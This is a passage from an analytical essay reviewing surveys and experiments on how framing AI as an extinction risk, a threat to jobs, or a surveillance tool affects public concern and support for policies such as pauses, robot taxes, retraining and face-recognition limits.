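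Audience members who had heard only a little about the argument before that evening raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, compared with 10 points for those who had heard a moderate amount and 3 for those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. Prior exposure would explain why the increases got smaller, but not why two estimates fell. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to follow the objections, including the idea that systems trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI, but ten people are too few to test this explanation.

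The Observatory and Harvard studies found nearly the same average shift, between 6 and 7 points, despite their very different audiences. Both figures are probably too high, since neither study had a control group or followed up with participants.

A master's dissertation at Oxford had a better design. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. The fear article covered only the danger. The hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

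The fear article raised people's perception of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers gave extinction the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and only a third as many as in the control group gave it the lowest. Readers found the article less credible than the others, which limited its effect.

The pattern was different for policy support. Participants said whether they would support a federal agency to regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and whether they would support a six-month pause on some AI development. All three articles raised support for the agency above the control group's. The hope article raised it the most, but the differences between the three were too small to distinguish from chance. The fear article raised support for the pause the most. Consistent with these results, participants who reported more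 fear were more supportive of both policies, and those who reported more hope were less supportive of a pause. Support for the agency was even more closely related to whether people thought regulation would work.

The difference may arise because people who support a regulator have to believe that officials can make AI safer, and an article about promising safety work encourages that belief. Supporting a pause only requires believing that the danger is bad enough to justify stopping. The experiment can't establish this explanation, because the author randomly assigned articles rather than feelings, and people who already wanted a pause may have been readier to say they were afraid. The author also concedes that the articles differed in more than emotional tone, and regrets testing so many things without firm hypotheses. A larger study is needed to test the fear article's advantage in raising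 support for a pause.

### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues, who found in a message test that extinction was the least compelling theme, doubt that warning of it can build a movement. They offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with anything unconnected to their own lives. They wrote in November 2025, before the insiders' warnings and the polls that followed, so the 2026 results are a reasonable test of their view. They already knew that about 60% of people told pollsters they were worried about losing control of AI. But they argued that this worry had not led to action, noting that hardly anyone searched online for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement.

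The argument about death rests on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues predict that a message like "everyone dies" will catch people's attention but that most will then dismiss it. In Politico's poll, only 22% dismissed the risk. The Oxford results are a better test, because readers of the fear article should have been the most defensive. They did doubt its credibility, but they still rated the risk highest and were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about it. People might still start avoiding the topic after the survey, which neither polls nor one-off experiments can rule out.

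People's tendency to misjudge exponential growth is well documented. If some ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. Someone who extends the first year's gain in a straight line expects only 22-fold growth in three years. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this is why forecasts of AI speeding up its own development feel unrealistic. Yet Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that, in an October 2026 poll for the Associated Press, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. People can dislike the speed they see without being able to project it, so they might still expect the danger much later than they should. Pollsters could check this by asking what people think AI will be able to do in three years.

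Trust in AI leaders could explain why concern about extinction is widespread even if few people have followed the argument. About half of Politico's respondents thought that leaders who warn of extinction mean what they say, even though those leaders have products to sell, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

The lack of a personal reference point is the hardest barrier to dismiss. People remember information better and engage with it more when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Nobody had lived through a full nuclear war in 1983 either, yet the television film *The Day After* changed opinion about nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues respond that everyone knew about Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is a fair reply, but it also means that people can use a similar event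 as a reference point.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk. Stories about one identifiable victim raised concern more than versions that gave statistics. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, was also the only invented one. This shows that a story can be compelling even if the danger it describes has not happened yet, but a story about extinction may not work as well, because a poisoning is far easier to picture than the end of humanity.

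The missing reference point does seem to matter for salience. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI off that list, so only about 2% did both. By that rough calculation, about 7% of the people who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, only slightly more than the roughly 5% of everyone else who did.

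Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives. Ortutay and Sanders quote a Minnesota truck driver, Ron Theusch, who can "just see a train of self-driving trucks" on his local motorway. Few people could describe losing control of AI in such detail. This makes people less likely to rank the issue highly, but they still say it matters when asked. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Jain's poll also predates the September warnings, which may have made AI a more pressing issue.

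### A pause, or only rules

Politico's respondents also chose between two statements. One was that AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, and the other was that development should continue because advanced AI could bring great benefits. Respondents preferred the pause by 48% to 31%. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% of Americans saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. The figure is higher if some people chose the pause for another reason, such as being content with the AI they have, a reason the words "good enough" suggest.

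Harris voters' fears about AI translated into support for a pause more often than Trump voters' fears did. Among Harris voters, 58% wanted a pause and 28% wanted to continue, while Trump voters split 44% to 40%. Trump voters' lower estimate of the risk explains some of this gap, but Trump has also argued that slowing down would help China. A voter can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still think it would be worse to let China build it first.

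Many people would probably have preferred continued development under strict rules, which neither of Politico's statements offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll published two days after Politico's, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but want to slow development, not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, while 73% were concerned about human survival. Many supporters must therefore have other reasons, which could include fear of scams or surveillance.

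Persuading more people that AI might kill everyone therefore adds little support for mandatory standards, because most of those it would persuade already support them. It could matter more for a pause, where opinion is closer to evenly divided. The Oxford experiment and the Existential Risk Observatory's follow-up study, *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, both support this. In the follow-up study, support for a six-month pause by AI companies on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, rose from 24% to 39% after participants read or watched the study's material. Support for a government moratorium if the companies did not pause on their own rose from 22% to 35%.

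Participants could also answer "maybe", and the share who did barely changed. On the government moratorium it stayed at 34%, while the share saying no fell from 44% to 31%. The messages seem to have reduced outright opposition without shrinking the undecided group much, though individuals may have moved in both directions. Both kinds of support rose in most of the surveys, but yes answers fell among people who saw one of the Fox News items. Some of the 15-point rise is probably politeness, and most participants did not say yes even immediately after hearing the argument that AI could cause extinction.

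Otto says that people who are aware of the risk often support a government-imposed pause, but he thinks a majority is unlikely to support regulation aimed specifically at preventing extinction rather than job losses.

Some politicians avoid choosing between a pause and safety standards by calling for a pause until rules are in place. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, told reporters that "we need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place" (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). He listed mandatory safeguards and a testing regime among those rules. Voters who want a pause and voters who want standards could both agree with him, but they would later disagree about which rules are good enough to let development resume.

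## Framing AI as a threat to jobs

Losing a job is much easier to picture than losing control of AI, so a warning about jobs should avoid the main weakness of a warning about extinction. Most people also already believe it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy how AI would affect employment over the next five years, and 66% expected fewer jobs while 24% expected more. The researchers then tested whether a politician could turn this worry into support for particular policies, and found that the politician mostly could not.

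### What a speech about jobs changed

The researchers registered their plan, then ran the experiment in October and early November 2024 with 11,418 adults, about a third from each country. A control group of 3,304 people read nothing. Everyone else read one of three short statements attributed to an invented politician.

In the pessimistic statement, automation and AI reduce the number of jobs, worsen working conditions and lower wages, while "tech tycoons" collect the benefits. The politician promises to protect workers. In the optimistic one, AI raises productivity, creates jobs and frees workers from routine tasks, and the politician promises to promote it. In the balanced one, the effects are uncertain, and the politician promises both to protect workers and to promote AI. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly to continue. They then said whether politicians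 should intervene on automation and AI, gave two arguments, and selected any number of policies from a list of nine.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how many percentage points each statement moved people's answers compared with that group. The margin of error is about 1.5 to 2.5 points either way, depending on the row. The five policy rows leave out 541 people who failed an attention check.

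| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Tax on firms that use robots | −1.6 | +0.5 | +2.4 |
| Curbs on big technology firms | +2.4 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Redistribution | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| Education and training | +5.7 | +5.1 | +3.3 |
| Tax credits for innovation | +3.8 | +3.9 | +0.4 |
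| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |

The pessimistic statement made people think more about job losses and raised demand for intervention to about 71%. The increase in demand was largest in Italy, at 10.8 points, and smallest in Germany, where chance could explain the 2.7-point rise. The evidence for a drop after the optimistic statement is weaker. In a simpler test that didn't adjust for people's age, education and other characteristics, a difference that large would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. "Intervene" is also vague, since someone who wants subsidies for AI could say yes.

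The pessimistic statement about jobs mostly failed to raise support for specific policies more than the optimistic one did. The two had the same effect on support for redistribution, which suggests that fear of losing jobs did not make people want it. Redistribution here covers a minimum wage, a universal basic income, higher unemployment benefits and lower taxes on labour. The pessimistic statement also did not raise support for curbs on technology firms any more than the optimistic one did, even though it blamed tech tycoons. Only the robot tax had clearly more support after the pessimistic statement, by 4 points. Tax credits for innovation had 3.4 points more support after the optimistic statement.

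Surprisingly, a cheerful statement about AI made people keener on a basic income. Perhaps reading anything about AI prompts people to tick more boxes. Or the groups may have become less alike, because some people quit when they reached the questions about the statement, and those who stayed may have been more diligent. Battiston and colleagues' results held when they reweighted their data to correct for differences in age, gender, education, income and employment, but this could not correct for differences in patience.

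The same problem affects another of their checks. When they kept only the people who had made fewer than three mistakes on those questions, the effects roughly doubled, and they suggest that the main results may therefore be underestimates. But the control group had no statement to answer questions about, so the check removed careless readers only from the other three groups. Some of the increase may come from comparing careful readers with an unfiltered control group.

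The nine policies did not include a pause, a ban or a safety law for the most capable systems. The closest was "stronger regulations on AI and social media", whose description in the survey concerned privacy, face recognition and control over data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a speech about jobs does little to raise support for the welfare state, but weaker evidence about whether it raises support for restraining AI development.

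### Petitions, and two months later

Participants could also support one of three petitions on the petition website Change.org. The petitions asked politicians to protect workers from AI, to promote AI, or to do both. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one, and the petition to protect workers was the most popular by a small margin.

The optimistic statement cut overall willingness to sign by 3 points, mostly for the petition to protect workers. The balanced statement cut it by 3.5 points, mostly for the petition to promote AI. The pessimistic statement made no detectable difference. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, therefore fits the optimistic and balanced statements but not the pessimistic one, which a campaign against AI would use. Such a campaign would have no detectable loss from talking about jobs, though it might lose some signatures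 when an opponent makes the optimistic statement.

Most people who could be persuaded to sign a petition about job losses were probably already worried about them before hearing from a politician. The pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs mainly among people who had started out optimistic, and they tended to move to the balanced petition or sign nothing. The clearest exception was among people over 65. The pessimistic statement raised their willingness to sign the petition to protect workers by 7.7 points, an effect that remained statistically significant after correcting for the many subgroups examined. Most of these people are presumably retired and so not at risk of losing a job to AI themselves.

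Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign the petition, but only 320 people, about 3%, did so on the website. Part of the gap arose because the polling company insisted that the link to the petition come at the very end of the survey. The researchers also couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so it is unknown whether any of the statements affected who signed.

Among people who signed a petition, 52% chose the balanced one, 36% the one to protect workers and 12% the one to promote AI. Battiston and colleagues treat this as a fall in polarisation, which they measure as four times the share of optimists times the share of pessimists. The index is 1 if the two camps are equal and include everybody, and 0 if either is empty. Before the experiment, 16% of the people with a classifiable view of AI and jobs were optimists and 52% were pessimists, which gives an index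 of 0.33. Counting signers of the pro-AI petition as optimists and signers of the worker petition as pessimists gives 0.17. Some of that fall comes from offering a balanced petition alongside the other two, which real campaigns rarely do.

In December 2024 and January 2025 the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again. People who had read different statements no longer differed in their demand for intervention or in their support for any policy. But with about 750 people per group, the margin of error on a difference in demand for intervention is about 5 points. The survey would probably have detected the full 6.7-point effect if it had lasted, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size. Coppock's experiments on other subjects suggest that half of an effect would remain after ten days. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump had also won an election and the German government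 had collapsed.

Many people in the follow-up were interested in the subject. About 40% had read an article or blog post about automation or AI, and a quarter had looked up a political leader's position. Half said they had become or would become politically active on the issue, but for most of them this meant talking to family, friends and colleagues.

### One's own job, or everyone else's

People worry more about AI's effect on jobs across the country than on their own. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) found that a majority of Americans and Germans saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. The same split appears in American surveys from 2026. *It's You, Not Me* (Akana, 2026) reports the results when the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asked workers whether AI was affecting their own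 job or career. People with postgraduate degrees were the only demographic group in which more agreed than disagreed, and only barely. More also agreed than disagreed among executives and among people working in information, professional and business services.

People who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but expect to keep their own aren't necessarily mistaken. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone could correctly expect fewer jobs while nine in ten workers correctly expected to keep theirs. Workers do see some risk to their own jobs. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker puts the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%.

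Political scientists disagree about whether self-interest or concern for the country, which they call "sociotropic" concern, drives support for policies. Most research on automation starts from self-interest, reasoning that a worker whose job is threatened by technology wants insurance in the form of benefits or retraining. Battiston and colleagues' results don't fit this well, because their pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention without raising people's estimates of their own chance of losing their jobs.

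*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) tested the self-interest theory by having people in Britain use AI instead of reading about it. In July 2023 the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age adults with ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They randomly assigned about half to use ChatGPT and the rest to work without it.

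The researchers predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs, more hostile to AI and more supportive of social policy. But the ChatGPT users were no more worried about their own jobs. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. As predicted, they were more supportive of government-provided training. They also placed themselves further to the left.

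Haslberger and colleagues think the users saw AI as good for themselves but bad for less adept people, whom they wanted the state to help. They didn't register this explanation in advance, so it needs to be tested in a new study. The increase in support for training also came entirely from men. If they are right, experience of AI could make people more willing to help displaced workers but less willing to restrict the technology that displaces them, which would be a problem for campaigners who want to slow AI down.

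Massimo Anelli and three colleagues tried to make the threat to people's own jobs more vivid by showing workers videos of a language model carrying out the most frequent core task in their occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and the regulation of AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. According to Haslberger and colleagues, in an earlier Spanish experiment by Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, 2022), information about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers.

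Two studies do not fit the idea that people favor restriction when they fear for themselves and compensation when they are concerned for others. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation, and this changed the levels of taxation and government handouts that the workers preferred. The political scientist Baobao Zhang also gave some people information about the risk to their own jobs, which changed their beliefs about automation but not their views on policy.

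Information about personal risk frightens some people and reassures others, depending on what they expected, so its average effect may hide opposite reactions. Arntz and colleagues found something similar when they showed people scientific findings about automation. Concern fell overall, but people's policy preferences shifted in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs about the future of work.

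Telling people that job losses are close doesn't seem to build much support for policies either. In March 2024 Zhang and Anil Menon randomly assigned American adults to read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that among the 2,440 participants, reading any of the forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment, but none of them raised support for a basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased people's worry about losing their jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a claim that disruption was imminent. People could doubt warnings of extinction "by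 the end of the decade" for the same reason.

### One worry, many remedies

Voters who agree that AI threatens jobs still have to choose a remedy, and most proposed remedies predate the threat. People already had opinions about the minimum wage and unemployment benefits for reasons unrelated to AI. In the weighting model, a speech about AI gives more weight to one consideration among many, so a person's overall opinion may barely change. People had no such existing opinions about whether politicians should "intervene", which probably explains why Battiston and colleagues found their largest policy effect on that question.

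Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, also found no effect of framing on policy support in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. About 8,000 people read about a firm that was introducing new labour-changing technology. One group read a news article that described only job and wage losses, while others also learned about possible benefits, such as new jobs and lower prices, either in general terms or with figures. The losses-only group judged the firm's decision the least fair, but the groups didn't differ in their support for any of eight government responses. Every group liked retraining best and restrictions on trade and skilled immigration least.

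All of these people read something about automation, so the experiment can't show what effect an article about job losses would have compared with reading nothing. Prices affected people's sense of fairness most, and people were much more likely to call automation fair when it cut a product's price by 20% to 50%. This suggests that pointing to cheaper goods might be an effective reply to warnings about job losses. Magistro and colleagues also mention one experiment, by Karen Jeffrey, in which rhetoric about unfairness did increase support for redistribution.

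Beliefs about who gains and who loses from AI may affect policy support more than worry does. Sophie Borwein and four colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and workers, and sorted them into four groups by their answers. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, they report that people who saw AI as a threat favoured policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, while more optimistic people preferred help with adapting, such as retraining. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, gives heavy regulation of businesses and bans on certain automated systems as examples of policies that could delay job losses. Beliefs about AI's effects already differed along party lines.

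Borwein and her colleagues only observed these differences, so they can't show that making someone more pessimistic would change which policy they prefer. Battiston and colleagues' results are weak evidence that it might, slightly. Support for a robot tax rose after the pessimistic statement and fell after the optimistic one. Support for education and training rose after both statements. It rose less after the pessimistic one, but that difference could be due to chance.

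Retraining is also unusual in that workers can do it themselves. Golin and Rauh found that workers who were more afraid of automation were more likely to plan to retrain, change occupation or join a union, and a worker can do the first two without any new law. Someone who sees keeping her skills current as her own duty may respond to a frightening article by looking for a course instead of writing to a legislator. That would help explain why fear of AI produces so little political demand.

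The evidence that people think this way is weak, however. Haslberger and colleagues asked whether the government should ensure training for everyone who wants it, and support rose after people had used ChatGPT. Magistro and colleagues, whose respondents put retraining first, also asked about government policy. Retraining may be popular because few people have reason to oppose it. People can support it whether they expect AI to create jobs or eliminate them, and they don't have to decide whether AI development should slow down.

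People can also blame job losses on immigration or trade rather than automation. In three experiments reported in Zhang's earlier paper, which Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) summarises, learning about automation did not make people less opposed to globalisation or more supportive of policies that prepare workers for technological change. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people kept their views on immigration and trade even after reading evidence that automation was by far the larger risk to jobs.

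In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) studied support for candidates who promise to protect workers from technological change. According to Battiston and colleagues, these promises worked less well than promises to protect workers from offshoring or immigration. Foreign competition and immigration give voters an obvious outsider to oppose, whereas AI comes partly from their employers and partly from apps they may enjoy using.

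Battiston and colleagues use findings like these to explain why parties had said so little about AI. They counted the topics in party leaders' Facebook posts and election programmes and found few mentions of AI or automation. They argue that a populist party gains little from an extreme message when most people hold moderate opinions, and that no party can be sure who the long-term losers will be. American politicians have since become less cautious. Casar has proposed a token tax and Kelly a retraining bill, which would give worried voters quite different things.

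### After layoffs became news

Most of this evidence predates the layoffs that led American lawmakers to discuss a bigger safety net in October 2026. Haslberger and colleagues collected their data in 2023, Menon and Zhang in early 2024, and Battiston and colleagues in late 2024. A pessimistic speech might have a larger effect now, because voters can check it against the experiences of people they know, or a smaller one, because they have already heard the message.

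Surveys from 2026 show that worry about AI had not made it a leading issue as of spring. In Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, 42% of respondents called AI a threat to the availability or quality of American jobs, while 28% called it an opportunity. But in a survey by the pollster David Shor, AI ranked 29th among the issues Americans considered most important, according to Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026).

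People also value their jobs for reasons other than pay, which the speeches in Battiston and colleagues' experiment mostly ignored. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 5,600 people in four countries that compared people with different reasons for working. In all four countries, among those who work mainly for the work itself, people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry tended to have a more negative view of AI's political effects. The author stresses that this is a correlation, but it suggests that a campaign could talk about the loss of work that people value as well as lost wages.

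Evidence from real elections so far points away from a backlash. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) compared American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They estimate that growth in AI vacancies equal to about 0.1% of the total raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 points. They credit the gain mostly to moderates rewarding the Democrats, who held the presidency, for a stronger local economy, and to educated workers moving in. They also note that Andrew Yang's 2020 presidential campaign, which centered on technological unemployment, failed to win broad support. Their data come from a period when AI was creating jobs in many places, so the study cannot show how voters would react to heavy job losses.

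New experiments may not settle much. One presented in April 2026, *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, corrects people's beliefs about the risk to their own jobs and measures the effect on their anxiety and policy views. Another, registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, received ethics approval in June 2026 and has a planned sample of 1,500, with 250 in each main group. On a yes-or-no question like the one about intervention, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size would be about 8 points. The experiment could easily miss an effect as large as the 6.7 points that Battiston and colleagues found, so even if it finds no effect, the jobs frame may still work as well as it did in 2024.

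## Framing AI as a tool of surveillance

Warnings about surveillance suggest remedies more readily than warnings about job losses, which worry people without pointing to any one remedy. Someone who objects to police scanning every face in a crowd can ask for a law that bans the practice or requires a warrant, and for limits on the data that an agency or employer may collect, buy or keep.

Under the surveillance framing, harm comes from governments and employers using AI that works as they intend, whereas under the extinction framing it comes from people losing control of AI. Better engineering doesn't solve the surveillance problem. A face-recognition system that never made a mistake would spare innocent people from wrongful arrest, but it would also track everyone else more reliably. The usual remedies also don't restrict the development of more capable models. A city's ban on police face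 recognition, for example, wouldn't stop a company there from training the most capable AI system in the world.

### Liberty against security

The classic framing experiment on civil liberties, reported in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997), predates the debate about AI. Participants watched one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which presented it either as a matter of free speech or as a disruption of public order. Those who watched the free speech story were more tolerant of the Klan. Additional data indicated that the stories worked by changing how important public order seemed, which is a change in a weight in the weighting model. Viewers could therefore become more willing to let the Klan rally without thinking any better of it.

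Nearly every use of AI surveillance can be framed as a threat to liberty or as a protection against crime. A camera that picks a wanted man out of a crowd also records everyone standing near him, and a journalist can lead with the arrest or with the recording of bystanders. Liberty and safety are both familiar and widely held values, so a campaigner who warns about lost liberty should expect a strong reply about crime. Chong and Druckman found that strong frames on opposite sides largely cancel each other out.

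Pollsters sometimes put both values into one question. The British questions in the table below come from Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*. The Center for Data Innovation asked internet users the older American question, which is reported in Biometric Update's *One in four Americans support strict government limits on facial recognition*. The newer one comes from *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), which reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. At the time of the poll, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

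| Question | Security first | Limits first |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: accept less privacy in public if it helps police catch criminals, or protect ordinary citizens' privacy? | 53% | 24% |
| Britain: fund 40 new vans that scan faces in town centres and high-crime areas? | 64% | 17% |
| US, older poll: limit face recognition even if that makes the public less safe? | 55% | 18% |
| US, 2026: must AI companies give the military full access, or may they restrict uses such as domestic surveillance? | 29% | 53% |

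Respondents strongly favor security when the gain is catching criminals, but a majority favors limits when the question is about the military and the example is spying at home. That question also mentions autonomous weapons, so some of the 53% may have been thinking of those instead. People who favor limits also may not oppose the technology itself. In the older American poll, only 26% wanted strict limits on face recognition, even before the question mentioned any loss of public safety.

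### Who is watched, and by whom

Most people seem to judge surveillance by whether the person being watched deserves it. *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition* (Kugler, 2023) reports three studies of Americans' comfort with government use of facial recognition. Participants were generally comfortable with using it to investigate serious crimes, to secure airports and schools, and in some cases to check identity. Most did not think that merely being in a public street or park should expose a person to it. They cared more about the purpose than the technique, and drew little distinction between matching a stored photograph of a suspect and scanning live camera feeds to find him, although civil liberties groups usually treat live scanning as much worse.

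Kugler's second study tested an argument popular with campaigners, that face recognition makes mistakes. Participants remained comfortable with targeted uses even after he gave them negative information about its accuracy. Campaigners who cite wrongful arrests may therefore be making the less useful argument. Kugler proposes a law, modelled on American wiretap rules, that would let police use face recognition only for serious crimes and only with a warrant.

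Support for phone tracking also depended on the situation in a 2020 American survey. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, almost 70% supported tracking the phone of someone who appeared likely to commit a crime. Support was below 50% in every other case, and more people opposed than supported tracking phones at protests or polling places.

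People judge uses of police AI one at a time, so a question about police AI in general can mislead. In Public First's *London and technology poll June 2026* (2026), 33% of Londoners supported police use of AI in general and 40% opposed it, yet they backed almost every specific use in the poll, and only 6% would rule out police AI entirely. A ban would prohibit uses that most Londoners support, so the 40% is not good evidence of demand for one. Answers to general questions also vary between sources. Sheffield Hallam University's *National consultation reveals public support for AI in policing* (2025) puts support across Britain above 60%. London may differ from the rest of the country, and a consultation may attract different respondents.

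People also care who runs the surveillance. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,003 Americans about when technology companies should hand over customers' data to government agencies that ask for it. Only 16% said "never" for the FBI, but 31% of the same respondents said it for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The gap probably reflects anger about deportations more than views about data. A 2019 Pew survey, described in Biometric Update's *Majority of U.S. adults support police facial biometrics use*, found that 56% of Americans trusted the police to use face recognition responsibly, but only 36% trusted technology companies and 18% trusted advertisers to do so.

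A surveillance message needs a watcher the audience fears and a victim the audience identifies with. "AI will help police find suspects" and "AI will help immigration agents find your neighbour" can describe the same software. The second message may persuade Democrats and repel Republicans, and the frame would then lose one of its advantages, its appeal to both parties.

### Monitoring at work

People have less reason to approve of surveillance at work, where the person being watched is usually not suspected of anything. In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) gave 2,172 Dutch adults a description of an assembly-line worker whose factory was introducing a safety system. The system watched continuously for faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of tiredness, and told workers what to do about them. Nikolova randomly varied only whether human supervisors, AI or both did the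 watching.

People thought the three systems were about equally effective. But they rated the AI system 0.44 standard deviations lower than the human supervisors on respect for workers' privacy and 0.39 lower on respect for their dignity. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person judging the AI system scored it lower on privacy than about two-thirds of the people judging human supervisors did. People also expected the job to be less satisfying and meaningful under the AI system, but only by 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nikolova had not planned the privacy and dignity analysis in advance, though effects this large in a sample this size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

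She had expected a human supervisor alongside the AI to soften the reaction, but it made almost no difference. The combined system scored 0.43 lower than human supervisors on privacy and 0.37 lower on dignity. Human oversight may reassure people who fear a wrong decision but do little for people who dislike being observed, since the AI is still watching them. This may be why the result seems to conflict with the London poll, in which 56% wanted police to use AI only as an assistant, with humans making the important decisions. The distinction matters because "human in the loop" is one of the most common safeguards that companies and governments offer.

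Nikolova's participants judged an imaginary worker, and most were probably not factory workers themselves. Evidence from workers is somewhat more favorable to monitoring. Equitable Growth (2024), an American think tank, surveyed workers and found no apparent link between poor health or well-being and monitoring meant to protect or support them. Monitoring meant to discipline workers or discourage them from speaking up was much more strongly linked to poor outcomes. These are correlations, and bad employers may both monitor punitively and make people ill in other ways. *Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence* (Lünich, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a conjoint study, also found that monitoring matters less than workload and training when employees choose between AI systems for their own workplace.

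Discussion seems to make people's views on workplace surveillance less absolute. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, ran a deliberative poll on the subject, in which people answer questions, discuss the issue and answer again. CDT (2025) reports that after the discussion, participants were less likely to say that employers should "always" or "never" be allowed to use a given form of surveillance, and more likely to support conditions on it. Support also rose for giving workers rights over their data and for prohibiting productivity monitoring that harms workers' health. A group that wants a flat ban on some kind of monitoring may therefore find more support in a quick poll than after a long discussion.

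### Widespread concern, little demand for bans

In June 2018, surveillance was among Americans' top concerns about AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 adults that month about 13 problems that governments and technology companies might have to manage. Each person saw five, chosen at random, and rated how important each was and how likely it was to affect many people within ten years. Four problems rated highest on both measures: AI-assisted surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, fake and harmful content online, cyberattacks, and data privacy. Problems closer to the extinction framing ranked lower, including a failure of military or infrastructure systems that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Zhang and Dafoe note that the news was covering the top four heavily at the time.

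By late 2025, other worries about AI were more common than surveillance. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that the most common fear was losing jobs to AI (64%), followed by people becoming dependent on it to think (56%). The survey can't show that concern about surveillance has fallen, because an AI company ran it and its questions differed from those asked in 2018. People may be as worried about surveillance as before, but more worried about something else.

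*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) shows that concern about surveillance can coexist with opposition to banning a surveillance technology. The study surveyed 1,028 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships, half in 2022 and half in 2023. Of these officials, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance in their communities between 2025 and 2050, a larger share than expected any other effect. Stricter data privacy rules were the most popular policy listed, with 80% support. But more officials opposed than supported banning police from using face recognition. Some may expect more surveillance without objecting to it, and some are responsible for police departments.

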